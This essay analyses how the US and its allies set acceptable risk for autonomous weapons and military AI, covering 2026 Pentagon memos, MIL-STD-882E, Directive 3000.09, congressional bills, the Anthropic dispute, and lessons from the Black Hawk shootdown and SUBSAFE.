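Enemy countermeasures can favour either fielding at once or waiting. If the weapon will be useful only until a fixed date six months away, fielding at once is better, by 12 to 10.5. But if the enemy needs six months of facing the weapon to learn how to defeat it, the force gets six useful months whenever it fields the weapon, and waiting is better, by 21 to 12.

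### The September 2026 counter-drone memo

On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo on Pentagon approval of systems that defend bases and other sites against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials must now treat delays in approving these systems as operational risks. The case for urgency is stronger for these systems than for AI in general, as the drone attack at Port Shuaiba illustrates.

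According to ExecutiveGov, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an official has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office, but the request is not automatically approved. Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need.

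A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If testing points to low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim or conditional approval while the paperwork continues. The department's announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, also says the memo does not change the rules for using these systems or authorise compromises to public safety.

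Much of this is sensible. Repeating an identical review delays a system without producing new evidence, and interim approval resembles the limited use in the example, provided that officials do limit it. But it is hard to decide what counts as the same use. An unchanged jammer that proved safe at a desert base may still interfere with aircraft near a city.

Requiring officials to explain refusals corrects the old bias towards caution, but it could create a bias towards approval. In the published accounts, officials must justify refusals but not approvals, so a busy reviewer with doubts may find it easier to approve. Requiring a short signed reason for either decision would record the risk of delay without making approval the easier choice.

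An incident in February, months before the memo, shows what a hasty approval can lead to. Hegseth had agreed to lend a laser weapon to the border agency for use at Fort Bliss, in Texas. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* reports that the agency's staff used it against metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug-cartel drones. They had not coordinated with the civil aviation authority, which temporarily closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. The laser apparently worked, and a safety review of the laser alone would probably not have caught the failures in identification and coordination.

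Hegseth issued a corrected version of the memo dated 5 November. It tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The correction was narrower, removing references to a deputy general counsel who was to help coordinate legal support and fielding reviews. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The Pentagon had not explained the change when Vincent reported it.

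### Urgent needs and permanent haste

A commander who expects an attack next week has a very short horizon, which in the example favours fielding the weapon at once. The commander also knows which troops are in danger, who lives nearby and what the unit would otherwise have to use. For that commander, a partly tested weapon may well be the safer choice.

Repeatedly choosing speed over testing can save fewer lives in the long run. Suppose a force treats each six-month period as an emergency and postpones testing every time. Each decision looks right by itself because it saves 12 lives in that period instead of 10.5. But after four such decisions the force has saved 48 lives, when a single three-month wait at the start would have saved 73.5. An urgent approval should therefore expire on a set date, and testing should begin the day the commander receives the weapon.

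The January memo is closer to the permanent kind. Seven weeks before the war with Iran began, Hegseth described a race lasting "for the foreseeable future" and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The 30-day target for new models depends on companies' release dates rather than commanders' needs. The counter-drone memo is more selective, because each request concerns a particular system and an interim approval can lapse, but the memo sets no end date for the policy as a whole.

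### How competition raises accepted risk

Two rivals can each end up taking more risk than either would choose alone. Suppose that skipping tests costs a side 3 units of harm from faults. It also puts that side ahead of a rival who tests, which is worth 5 units to the leader and costs the other side 5. If both skip, neither gets ahead. One side's results are then:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
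|---|---|---|
| This side tests | 0 | −5 |
| This side skips tests | +2 | −3 |

Each side is better off skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both skip them and end up at −3. If both had tested, they would have ended up at 0.

This result depends on how large a lead a side gains by skipping tests. If most of the delay comes from contracts and factories, the lead may be worth only 2 units. A side that skips tests would then score −1 against a rival that tests, and −3 instead of −2 against one that doesn't, so each side should test regardless of what the other does. A government that wrongly blames testing for its delays can therefore convince itself that it must race when it doesn't need to.

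Whether a side tests can also depend on what it expects its rival to do. If getting ahead is worth 2 units but falling behind means losing 5, each side will test as long as it expects the other to, but will skip testing once it suspects the other of skipping. Neither side can easily watch the other's tests, so each has to judge from what the other publishes and buys.

In a debate reported in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, both teams accepted that the United States must develop AI quickly, but they disagreed about whether rapid acceleration would improve its security or lead to escalation. The side in favour argued that falling behind in technology was the most dangerous risk, and that adopting an imperfect strategy now was better than waiting for a perfect one. A Chinese planner could cite Hegseth's memo to make the same case, just as American officials cite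 Chinese procurement.

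## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In his memos, Hegseth tells officials to worry more about delay, but he does not say how much risk a particular weapon may carry. The American military decides that through risk acceptance, in which a named official agrees in writing to use a system despite a known danger that engineers have not removed. Greater dangers require the agreement of a more senior official.

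### Military Standard 882

The procedure comes from Military Standard 882, a Pentagon document on system safety first issued in 1969. The current edition, 882E, dates from 2012, and the Department of Defense requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to follow it.

Engineers first list the hazards and rate each one for severity and probability. Then they reduce the risk, preferably by designing the hazard out. If they can't, they turn to a safety device, then a warning, and rely on procedures and training only as a last resort. (The developers of Patriot went straight to the last resort when they left operators to catch the software's errors.) After checking that the changes worked, the engineers ask an official to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and they track it for as long as the system is in use.

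A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal hazards could make someone miss a day's work, and negligible hazards could cause only less harm than that. The matrix combines these categories with the chance of a mishap over the life of the item. The probability figures are examples from an appendix, and a programme may replace them with its own.

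| Chance over the item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

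A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk. The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, can accept a serious risk, and the service's acquisition executive can accept a high one. For serious and high risks, a representative of the troops who will use the system must also agree.

### An interceptor in the matrix

Suppose a company builds a battery of interceptor drones to protect an air base. Once activated, the battery attacks approaching drones by itself, though an operator can stop it. One hazard is that it attacks a friendly helicopter. That could kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic, which leaves only the probability to determine.

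Each battery will track 10,000 friendly aircraft over its service life. In testing, the system met 3,000 and attacked none, so by the rule for clean trials its error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, each battery would make about ten wrongful attacks, which puts the hazard in the "frequent" row and makes the risk high. The company's simulations suggest a rate of 1 in 50 million. The chance of a wrongful attack over the battery's life would then be 1 in 5,000, which lowers the hazard to "remote" and the risk to serious.

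Both estimates fit the same test record, but which official makes the decision depends on which estimate is used. Anyone who wants to keep the decision at the lower level has a motive to prefer the simulator. Using trials alone, testers would need about 30 million clean ones to show that the hazard is remote.

The result also depends on whether the programme assesses a single battery or the whole fleet. If the simulations are right and the force buys 200 batteries, the chance that at least one attacks a friendly aircraft is about 4%, which counts as "probable" and makes the risk high again. The standard describes probability separately for a single item and for a fleet, so a programme has to choose which to use and should say why.

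882E notes that engineers can rarely estimate the failure probability of software and can't take it from past data, so it adds a method that classifies software by how much control it has and how bad a mishap could be. If software could cause a death, engineers have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth, even if an operator would have time to intervene. If the programme skips this work, the standard treats the software's contribution as a high risk. This gives programmes a reason to engineer software carefully without requiring them to know its failure rate. But it assumes that engineers can tell what a program will do by reading its code, which they can't do with a neural network.

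A more basic limitation is that the severity scale gives the same rating, catastrophic, to the death of one pilot and the loss of an airliner with 290 people aboard. It has no separate category for a war with a neutral state. The matrix also excludes harm from an enemy drone that the interceptor misses, because that is a failure of effectiveness. The official who signs off on the risk has to consider that harm separately, usually without a numerical estimate.

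Someone in uniform can object on behalf of the helicopter's crew. Airline passengers, people living near the base and an allied government whose aircraft use the same airspace have no such representative, and the American official who accepts the risk may never have to answer to them.

### Three officials, twice

Directive 3000.09 adds a higher-level review. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, three officials must all approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs three approvals again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering.

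Before development, they check that the design allows for human judgment and limits on time and area, and that it "accounts for risks to non-targets". They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for evidence that the system, its training and its screens work, that engineers can correct it quickly, and that someone will monitor changes in how and where troops use it. If the algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets change substantially, the system must go through the whole process again.

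Many weapons are exempt from it, including semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Operator-supervised systems are also exempt if they protect uncrewed vehicles, or if they defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target only objects, not people. An office must document the reason for any exemption before development and again before fielding.

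The invented interceptor would therefore need no senior review as long as it defends the base and an operator can stop it. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit the same exemption. The exemption is understandable because waiting for approval is most dangerous in air defence, but the best-documented wrongful attacks have also happened there. If a unit took the interceptor to the front to hunt drones, the exemption would no longer apply, and the commander would need the three officials' approval.

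When there is an urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in these reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The waiver clause sets no expiry date. A separate paragraph requires a legal review even when these reviews are waived.

The directive requires that autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the three officials must verify that they do. Because the directive does not define what is appropriate, the officials who approve a weapon also decide what standard it must meet. This flexibility is useful, as American diplomats argued in 2016, but it means that two sets of officials could reach opposite decisions about the same weapon and both comply with the policy.

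### What is known about the reviews

The Pentagon has not published a list of weapons that have passed or failed the senior review. In November 2023 a spokeswoman would not tell reporters whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was even being assessed. Congress has since ordered annual reports on approvals and deployments until 2029. A section of the fiscal 2026 defence law concerns notification of waivers under the directive. It adds legal reviews to those reporting rules, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation. Members of Congress may therefore know how often the three officials reject a weapon, but the public doesn't.

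A short list of reviewed weapons would not prove that the policy is lax or strict. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that around 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, such as the Phalanx guns that defend ships. Most weapons of that kind would be exempt from review. A company might also avoid the review by adding an operator's approval to the design, and the policy would then have made the weapon safer without leaving any record.

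There is better evidence about the level below, where individual projects are run. On 14 October GAO reported on ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon, including software that identifies targets. Officials on six of them had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Projects are supposed to identify risks, so six out of ten isn't alarming by itself. Ten projects are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage. But a programme manager who doesn't know the principles will struggle to tell a superior which risks need sign-off.

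### The revision due in September

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, set a 3 September deadline for a new version of the directive and ordered yearly reviews of it. No revised text has appeared in public, so we can't say what would change. A 2023 law requires the department to tell Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, so a revision could exist that the public hasn't seen.

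In the memorandum, the White House complains of "undue bureaucracy" and wants "unnecessary barriers" removed, but it also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Read literally, this requirement is stricter than the 2023 directive, which allows weapons that nobody can monitor once they are out of radio contact. The words "as needed" may leave room for such weapons. The memorandum does not mention the three officials or the exemptions, so the Pentagon could keep or rewrite both.

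Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum appeared. In the letter, he objects more to the speed of the revision than to the revision itself (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He doubts that 90 days is long enough to analyse how weaker safeguards would affect American troops. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians or soldiers in an allied country, that country's government might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such deaths by feeding false signals to a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too soon.

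This argument is useful because it turns a safety concern into a military one. A force that loses an air base after one wrongful attack is less effective, whatever the weapon's hit rate. Gallego gives no example of an ally withdrawing a base over an autonomous weapon, and asks whether the department has assessed the danger. Gallego's letter also includes questions about what protects civilians in host countries, whether allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the group that runs the Pentagon's drone programmes has any staff working on civilian harm.

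There is a good case for some revision of the policy, mostly to cover more systems or state the rules more precisely. Just Security has shown that the definitions leave some cases unclear, and CSIS wants the rules to cover targeting software. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* argues that better definitions won't be enough and that human control has to be built into the systems. Reviewing the policy every year also makes sense, because the technology changes every few months. The case for a lighter weapons review is weaker, because there is little evidence that the review has delayed weapons that troops needed, and the exemptions and the waiver already deal with the most urgent cases.

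### Two bills in Congress

Congress is considering a statute that, unlike the directive, would bind the department until Congress repealed it. The Senate Armed Services Committee put a version into its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). This version largely follows a proposal by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

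The Senate draft would write the directive's review process into law. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or end an engagement. The weapon needs a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and it must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. People must also retain "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, and no AI may decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports, quoting the bill, that it would also bar the use of the technology to monitor or profile people in the United States.

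It is unclear how the requirement to intervene would apply to a drone whose radio link is jammed. The rule would change little if a timer that ends the mission is enough, but it would ban the use of autonomy that commanders want most if an operator must always be able to reach the weapon. A bill published by Coons in the U.S. Senate (2026) suggests a way to handle such differences. It would have the secretary sort every system by the level of human judgment needed to reduce the danger to troops and civilians. Officials would then have to decide what "appropriate" means for each category before any particular weapon came up for approval.

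The House version requires the Pentagon to rewrite its policy but leaves most of the content to the department. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, the new policy must set "risk-informed" requirements for approval, testing, human involvement and audits, and provide for rapid revalidation, meaning quick new checks after a system changes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes language extending the policy to software used for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". That would include the kind of system that staff used to prepare the strike on Minab. The 2023 directive probably leaves such systems out.

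A law that combined the detail of the Senate bill with the coverage of the House bill would be stronger than either, but neither bill is law yet. The House passed its bill on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the vote as 219 to 206, while Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* gives it as 216 to 212. Eight days earlier, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to open debate on its own bill, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats cited the war with Iran and the size of the budget, not the rules on autonomy.

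The bill was still pending in early December and will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, so the senators who wrote most of the stricter language will have more influence next year. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is planning a new command for autonomous warfare. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command's organisers wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate for it.

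### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Much of this activity followed a dispute over whether a supplier may limit how its models are used. The Claude models, made by the American AI company Anthropic, were the first commercial language models cleared for the military's classified networks. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

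President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. That designation exists to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable. The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that it was undemocratic for a company to limit what the military could do. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's board.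 Commanders also can't rely on a tool when planning an operation if its maker might object halfway through.

Both sides have a point, because "setting limits" can mean several things. Suppliers have always declined to sell products for some purposes, and the buyer can go elsewhere. A company that warns of a fault provides evidence that might not be available from anyone else. The government's objection is much stronger when a supplier can switch off or alter a system that troops already depend on.

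NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that the military relies on. It also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this order as applying to any AI company that wishes to limit how the government uses its products. Agencies may make exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. These conditions are tighter than those the directive sets for waiving a weapon's review.

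The Pentagon is entitled to refuse a contract whose terms it dislikes, but treating the supplier as a security threat could make the military less safe. The warnings about Patriot's software never reached its crews, and a company that expects to lose all its government business for saying its product is unfit for a task has a reason not to give such warnings.

Anthropic's limits would also have been a poor substitute for public rules. They bound only one company's models, the public had no vote on them, and other companies were willing to supply the military without them. Yet "any lawful use" is a loose standard when no American statute bans autonomous weapons and the policy governing them is awaiting revision. The Senate draft addresses the same concern more legitimately, because legislators would set the limit and voters could remove them for it.

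*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that a judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March, but the Pentagon said its ban still stood, and two lawsuits were continuing in June. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, told Freedberg that the memorandum came too late to affect those cases but could give the administration a "do-over". Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was reportedly using another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, which the memorandum's exceptions would allow.

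### Britain and France

British rules place more weight on the person who operates a dangerous system. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety assessment was a paper exercise and that responsibility was spread across too many people. The armed forces then appointed "duty holders", senior people in the operating chain of command who are personally responsible for risks to life. A duty holder has to show that each risk is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this standard, they may reject a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

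In the United States, officials who buy weapons make most decisions to accept risk. A British duty holder is closer to the people who might die and has to justify every safety measure left out. But the British system grew out of aircraft accidents, and it is better suited to managing hazards to crews and people nearby than to preventing attacks on the wrong target in war, where the attacker's duties come mainly from the law of war.

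The Ministry of Defence added rules for AI in November 2024 with Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. Each main branch of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Project teams assess ethical risks as well as technical ones, and the most serious can be escalated to ministers. This makes political responsibility more explicit than under the American directive, whose highest signatories are officials below the secretary.

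Britain is no clearer about how much human control is needed. Its policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and what counts as appropriate depends on the context. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

France has set a political limit instead. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said in 2019 that France would not entrust decisions of life and death to a machine. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee advised it to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons. But the committee defined these as systems that can both change their own operating rules beyond the limits set for them and use lethal force without assessment by commanders. A loitering drone that picks its own target inside an approved area could fall outside that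 definition, although Americans would call it autonomous. The French rule is therefore firmer than the American one but forbids much less.

### Dividing the decision

Engineers and independent testers are best placed to judge how often a weapon will make mistakes in given conditions, but they have no special authority to decide how many missed threats are as bad as one wrongful attack.

Programme managers know a weapon's history in detail, but their superiors judge them on cost and schedule. Those incentives may not matter when a hazard could bruise a mechanic, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether a battery may fire near an air route. Suppliers also have a financial interest. Anthropic lost a contract by arguing for caution, but most suppliers will want the sale.

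Commanders know who is in danger and what alternatives they have, and they can justify a choice by the needs of the campaign, as McChrystal did in Afghanistan. But a commander under attack has strong reasons to give less weight to the safety of people outside the unit. Commanders also change every year or two, so two successive captains of the same ship could hold very different views about how much risk to airliners is acceptable.

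Ministers, or in the United States the secretary of defense and other senior appointees, have the clearest mandate to choose between harms to different groups. But they can lose track of how a weapon performs, especially after cutting the staff who would tell them. Legislators move too slowly to set a risk threshold for each weapon, as this year's defence bill shows, but they can set the outer limits, require records and stop ministers from quietly dropping the rules.

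Ministers, engineers and commanders could therefore share the decision without making it vague. For each kind of use, a minister would set a range for how bad a wrongful attack is compared with a missed threat. Near civil air routes, for example, it might count as between 5 and 20 times as bad, which puts the threshold between 83% and 95%. For a warship in empty sea, the threshold could be as low as the 10% in the earlier example. Engineers would work out which settings keep the system within the range, and how sure they are of that. A commander could choose a threshold within the range or above it, but would need a superior's signed approval, with an expiry date, to go below it.

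Officials would have good reasons to dislike this. An enemy who learned the figures could fly its aircraft so that they stayed just under the threshold, so the range would have to be secret but open to a legislative committee. A leaked document stating how many sailors a navy would risk to avoid hitting an airliner would also be very hard to defend in public. But every weapon with a cut-off already implies such a ratio, and nobody has to defend it while it stays unwritten.

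Writing it down still wouldn't give the people under the flight path any say. A force could assign someone, such as a specialist in civilian harm, to argue for them, and require the official who signs to answer any objection in writing. Allied governments could ask for the same before they let autonomous weapons operate from their territory, and Gallego's warning about bases gives them some leverage. Civilians in an enemy country have no leverage, and depend on the law and on how seriously the attacking side's officials take it.

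## Keeping the chosen balance over time

A year after engineers set a weapon within the range of engagement thresholds a minister approved, it may be operating well outside that range without anyone having decided to change it. Sometimes the surroundings change, as when a battery moves from empty desert to the edge of an air route. Software updates and enemy countermeasures alter how well the system distinguishes threats from non-threats. Crews change their habits too. An officer who has just lost soldiers to a drone may tell operators to stop querying doubtful tracks, and the next crew may learn this as the normal way to work.

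Crews tend to drop checks because a check takes time every day and they almost never see it prevent anything. Suppose a second radar check cuts the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft from 1 in 1,000 missions to 1 in 5,000. Over 100 missions, a unit that skips the check still has a 90% chance of no shootdowns, compared with 98% for a unit that makes it. Nine in ten units that skip it will therefore conclude from experience that they don't need it. Fifty such units would have five shootdowns between them on average, compared with one if they all made the check. Only the force as a whole could see that difference in its records.

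The balance can also shift towards caution. The Air Force banned Patriot fire after the second shootdown of 2003, when the missile threat was fading. But a force that keeps such a ban after the threat returns will let through attacks it could have stopped.

### The Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15s patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and an AWACS radar aircraft was there to control the traffic. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, blames the accident on what he calls practical drift, in which units gradually move away from written procedures because other ways of working suit their daily tasks better.

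The written rules required fighters to search the zone with radar before any other aircraft entered. Army helicopters regularly went in first, but the F-15 pilots believed that nobody was ahead of them that morning. The helicopter crews didn't know they were supposed to change their IFF code when they crossed the border, and had long used the wrong one. They also stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. Nobody on the AWACS was clearly responsible for tracking helicopters inside the zone, where they kept disappearing behind mountains.

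When the F-15 pilots found the helicopters on radar, they got no reliable reply identifying the aircraft as friendly, and the AWACS crew did not warn them. The pilots flew past to look, mistook the Black Hawks for Iraq's Soviet-built Hind helicopters, and fired. The encounter took about eight minutes.

The operation had run for almost three years without such an accident. Snook argues that the Army and Air Force units usually had little to do with each other, so their different habits did not clash. That morning they suddenly depended on each other, and each assumed the others were following the written rules.

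Software keeps applying the rule it has, so it does not drift in this way, but that can be more dangerous. An automatic battery using the official IFF codes would have treated the Army helicopters as suspicious on every flight, and might have shot one down in the first week. But if the force had first run the battery with its launchers disconnected, the log would have listed every helicopter using the wrong code, and someone could have corrected the codes long before the accident. Automatic systems can therefore help a force notice drift among its people, if someone reads the log and asks why practice differs from the rule.

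### Whether good management can prevent accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He judged technologies by two properties. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other so quickly, or with so little slack, that nobody can step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident in which several small faults combine, however good its managers are. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the design, not because they are frequent.

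Extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact. Perrow also thought that complex, tightly coupled systems put contradictory demands on managers, because tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise.

Researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to manage both effectiveness and safety. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, describes flight operations on American aircraft carriers. In quiet periods the crew follows rank, but when the deck is busy, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Later writers often repeat the story of a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on deck. The ship sent its airborne planes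 to land bases until someone found the tool, and its commanders commended the sailor the next day. Almost the whole crew of a carrier changes every few years, and the researchers thought this kept the crew training constantly. But Hawley found that Patriot crews moved on before they became proficient, so the damage from turnover seems to depend on how seriously a force trains the replacements.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a long list of close calls and concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to favour the Berkeley group. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, thinking it was an intruder, and set off the sabotage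 alarm. Because of faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm there sounded as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing. Sagan added that commands often learned little from close calls because they had reputations to protect.

For autonomous weapons, Perrow's theory predicts accidents where many systems share data and fire quickly. One radar's false track could reach several batteries, and each could fire on it while working as designed. The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 fits his account because the new practice of keeping launchers on standby was one of the causes. His remedy would be to slow the system down, for example with a pause between shots, or to do without it.

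The high-reliability research suggests that a force can operate dangerous weapons safely if its crews practise constantly and anyone can call a halt. But it attributes this safety to people close to the work who notice when something is odd, and nobody is near a drone that searches alone for two hours. Sagan's work gives reason to expect that armed forces will explain away their near misses, especially where secrecy keeps outsiders from checking.

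Neither Perrow's theory nor high-reliability theory yields an accident rate, and both are hard to refute. If a complex system goes 20 years without a disaster, a follower of Perrow can say that the disaster is still to come, while admirers of a high-reliability organisation that has a disaster can say it had stopped being highly reliable. The theories are more useful for deciding what to do after an accident. A force that has the same accident twice probably has a management problem, but one that fixes every known fault and keeps having new kinds of accident should consider simplifying the system before adding another safeguard.

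### SUBSAFE

The US Navy has one of the best-regarded programmes for preventing drift. On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The court of inquiry thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let sea water into the engine room. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. A shipyard had recently tested 145 of them with ultrasound, under orders not to delay the boat, and found about 14% to be substandard, which implies more than 400 substandard joints across the boat.

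The Navy created SUBSAFE that December. It covers only keeping sea water out and getting the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. It doesn't cover fire, navigation or weapons. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to USS Miami and damaged it so badly that the Navy scrapped it, but this was not a SUBSAFE failure.

Within that scope, a part counts as safe only if there is "objective quality evidence", meaning a measurement, test or observation that someone else can verify, so an experienced welder's word is not enough. The Navy also divides authority, as the engineer Nancy Leveson describes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, may choose only among options that a separate technical authority has accepted. A safety and quality office checks that both have followed the rules.

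SUBSAFE auditors inspect shipyards and headquarters as well as each boat before it is certified. Anyone who opens a certified pipe or valve must record the work and test it again, or the boat loses its clearance to dive to full depth. The Navy also checks the programme for drift. It reviewed all of SUBSAFE in 1984 and set up the independent safety office the following year.

From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. It has since lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification. This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because early submarines were primitive. In the 18 years before SUBSAFE the Navy lost three boats, one to a battery fire, one to a collision and one, USS Thresher, to flooding. If flooding would have kept sinking one boat every 18 years without SUBSAFE, we would expect 3.5 such losses in the 63 years since, and the chance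 of none would be about 3%. A rate based on one sinking is unreliable, and submarines have improved for other reasons, but SUBSAFE very probably helped.

The system can still fail if the evidence is false. For more than 30 years, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. A colleague exposed the fraud in 2017 after noticing altered records.

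### What carries over to weapons software

A force could copy SUBSAFE's narrow scope by listing the few functions that must always work, such as the arming switch, the area boundary, the expiry of permissions and the log. These are small programs that rarely change, so engineers can test them thoroughly and sometimes prove how they will behave. Anyone who altered one would have to record the change and retest the program before the weapon flew. If developers kept the target-recognition software separate from these programs, they could update it every week without recertifying them.

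The standard of evidence also applies to new versions. A company might say that its new version makes fewer mistakes, but the force would accept this only if somebody else could reproduce the result. The division of authority would stop a programme manager who is behind schedule from deciding that a test is unnecessary.

Recognition software doesn't fit the scheme, because nobody can inspect a neural network part by part as an inspector can examine 3,000 pipe joints. A sound joint also usually stays sound for years, and the sea pressure at a given depth is always the same, but a version of the software that works in June may fail in July because the enemy has changed its camouflage. A force can therefore certify that a drone will stay inside its area, but it still has to rely on statistical tests that go out of date to assess the risk that the drone will attack a bus there.

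SUBSAFE also deals with an easier conflict between safety and effectiveness. A flooded submarine can't fight, so the two mostly require the same thing, and a boat without its certificate can stay in harbour. A base under drone attack has to defend itself immediately, and certification can't determine how many missed drones are as bad as one wrongful attack. The US Navy also has only about 70 submarines, while Hegseth wants hundreds of thousands of autonomous systems.

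### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have ended in a wrongful attack but did not, such as when a crew cancels an engagement after the software mislabels an airliner. Near misses happen more often than accidents, so a force can learn from them sooner. If there are ten near misses for every shootdown, the 50 units in the earlier example would have about 50 without the second radar check and 10 with it. A central office would have a good chance of noticing the difference after the first few shootdowns, or even before the first one.

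American civil aviation has worked this way since 1976. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

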